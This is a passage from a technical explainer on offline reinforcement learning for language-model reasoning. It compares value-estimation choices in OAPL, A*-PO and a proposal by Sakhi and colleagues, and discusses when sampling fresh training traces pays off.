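for some number τ that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If V̂ is too low, Z is above 1 and τ is positive. For traces with large A, ρ then grows roughly in proportion to A/β instead of exponentially. Sakhi and colleagues call this implicit pessimism, because the policy commits less to the best-scoring traces than the soft Bellman equation would have it do. If V̂ is too high, τ is negative, and the policy overshoots its targets and becomes very sensitive to small errors in A.

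The stuck value at the start of this section had a mild effect, with Z = 1.13 and a success rate of 71.4% instead of 73.1%. The effect is much larger on hard problems at small β. If the old copy solves a problem 1% of the time and β is 0.03, the soft Bellman optimum solves it on almost every attempt. Using the mean reward of 0.01 as V̂ gives a policy that solves it 48% of the time.

Sakhi and colleagues prove that OAPL's formula for V̂, applied to a finite group, makes τ negative on average when it should be positive. In practice, Ritter and colleagues use two values of β. Sakhi and colleagues explain that the larger one, used to estimate V̂, moves V̂ towards the mean reward and makes τ positive. The offline version of A\*-PO that Oh and colleagues tested also used a larger β for the value (0.5) than for the policy (0.001). For a problem solved half the time, this gives V̂ = 0.72, whereas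 the soft value at β = 0.001 is 0.999. Using a larger β for the value than for the policy therefore makes the loss more cautious.

Their own proposal sets V̂ to the group's mean reward minus β, which guarantees that τ is at least 1. On the 1% problem, this gives a success rate of about 25%. But when every answer in a group is wrong, A equals β for each of them, so the training target makes each wrong answer e times as likely. That may help keep the policy near familiar text, but it is an undesirable way to learn from four wrong answers.

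Sakhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with four solutions per prompt. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with traces up to 32 updates old, then increased the age to 128 and 256 updates. Their version remained stable throughout, while OAPL collapsed at small β and became unstable on the older traces. But they ran OAPL with a single β, the setting their theory predicts will fail, instead of the two β values that Ritter and colleagues used. The results support the theory about τ but don't show that the new formula beats OAPL in practice.

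The theory also assumes unlimited traces from the old copy. Ten stored solutions to one problem are a negligible share of everything the model could write, so a sufficiently flexible policy could meet all ten targets for any value of V̂ by moving probability to or from unseen text. With a fixed set of traces, the caution therefore depends on the network treating similar solutions alike.

### When fresh traces are worth their cost

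Estimates of a prompt's soft value never go out of date, because the reference model doesn't change. A\*-PO, as originally described in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, therefore estimates the values once in advance and then trains on a single fresh solution per prompt. It needs fresh solutions because they show what the changed policy gets wrong.

Occasionally sampling new traces may be enough for that. Ritter and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write code in two rounds. They sampled eight solutions to each problem, dropped the problems where all eight were wrong, and made one training pass of about 400 updates. They then sampled again on 4,000 problems and made four more passes. On 279 programming problems, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO.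 Its training used about 200,000 samples, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four checkpoints on those same 279 problems, which slightly inflates the model's measured accuracy but doesn't affect the difference in samples.

Refreshing also makes up for caution in any single round. With the formula of Sakhi and colleagues, one round at β = 0.03 takes the 1% problem to about 25%, and a second round starting from there takes it above 99.9%. But replacing the reference model each time weakens the penalty for leaving the original model, because two exact rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/2.

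The case for sampling again is strongest for problems with no correct stored solution. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight samples all fail about 66% of the time. Once training on other problems has raised the model's success rate to 30%, all eight fail only 6% of the time. New samples also help when the policy has started making mistakes that don't appear in the stored traces, which is how Wang and colleagues explain OREO's continued gains over three rounds.

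A single fixed set of traces can teach a model a lot when the model already solves most of the problems some of the time. Future Policy Approximation reached 73% on a 500-problem subset of MATH after about three hours on two GPUs, including one hour to generate the traces. DAPO, an online method related to GRPO, took about 17 hours to reach the same score. A second cycle of sampling and training would bring the offline total to about six hours. A developer comparing many settings can also reuse the same traces for every run, which an online method can't do.

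A small sample of the trained policy's own solutions can show whether the stored traces need refreshing. The developer has the policy write a few hundred solutions, grades them and computes the whole-trace residual on each. The average of these residuals is one of the two quantities that limit the policy's shortfall in the inequality from Yuan and colleagues' proof, and it is the one that can't be measured from stored traces. If it is much further from zero than the average on stored traces, the policy is writing text that those traces don't cover, and more passes over the same data are unlikely to correct this.
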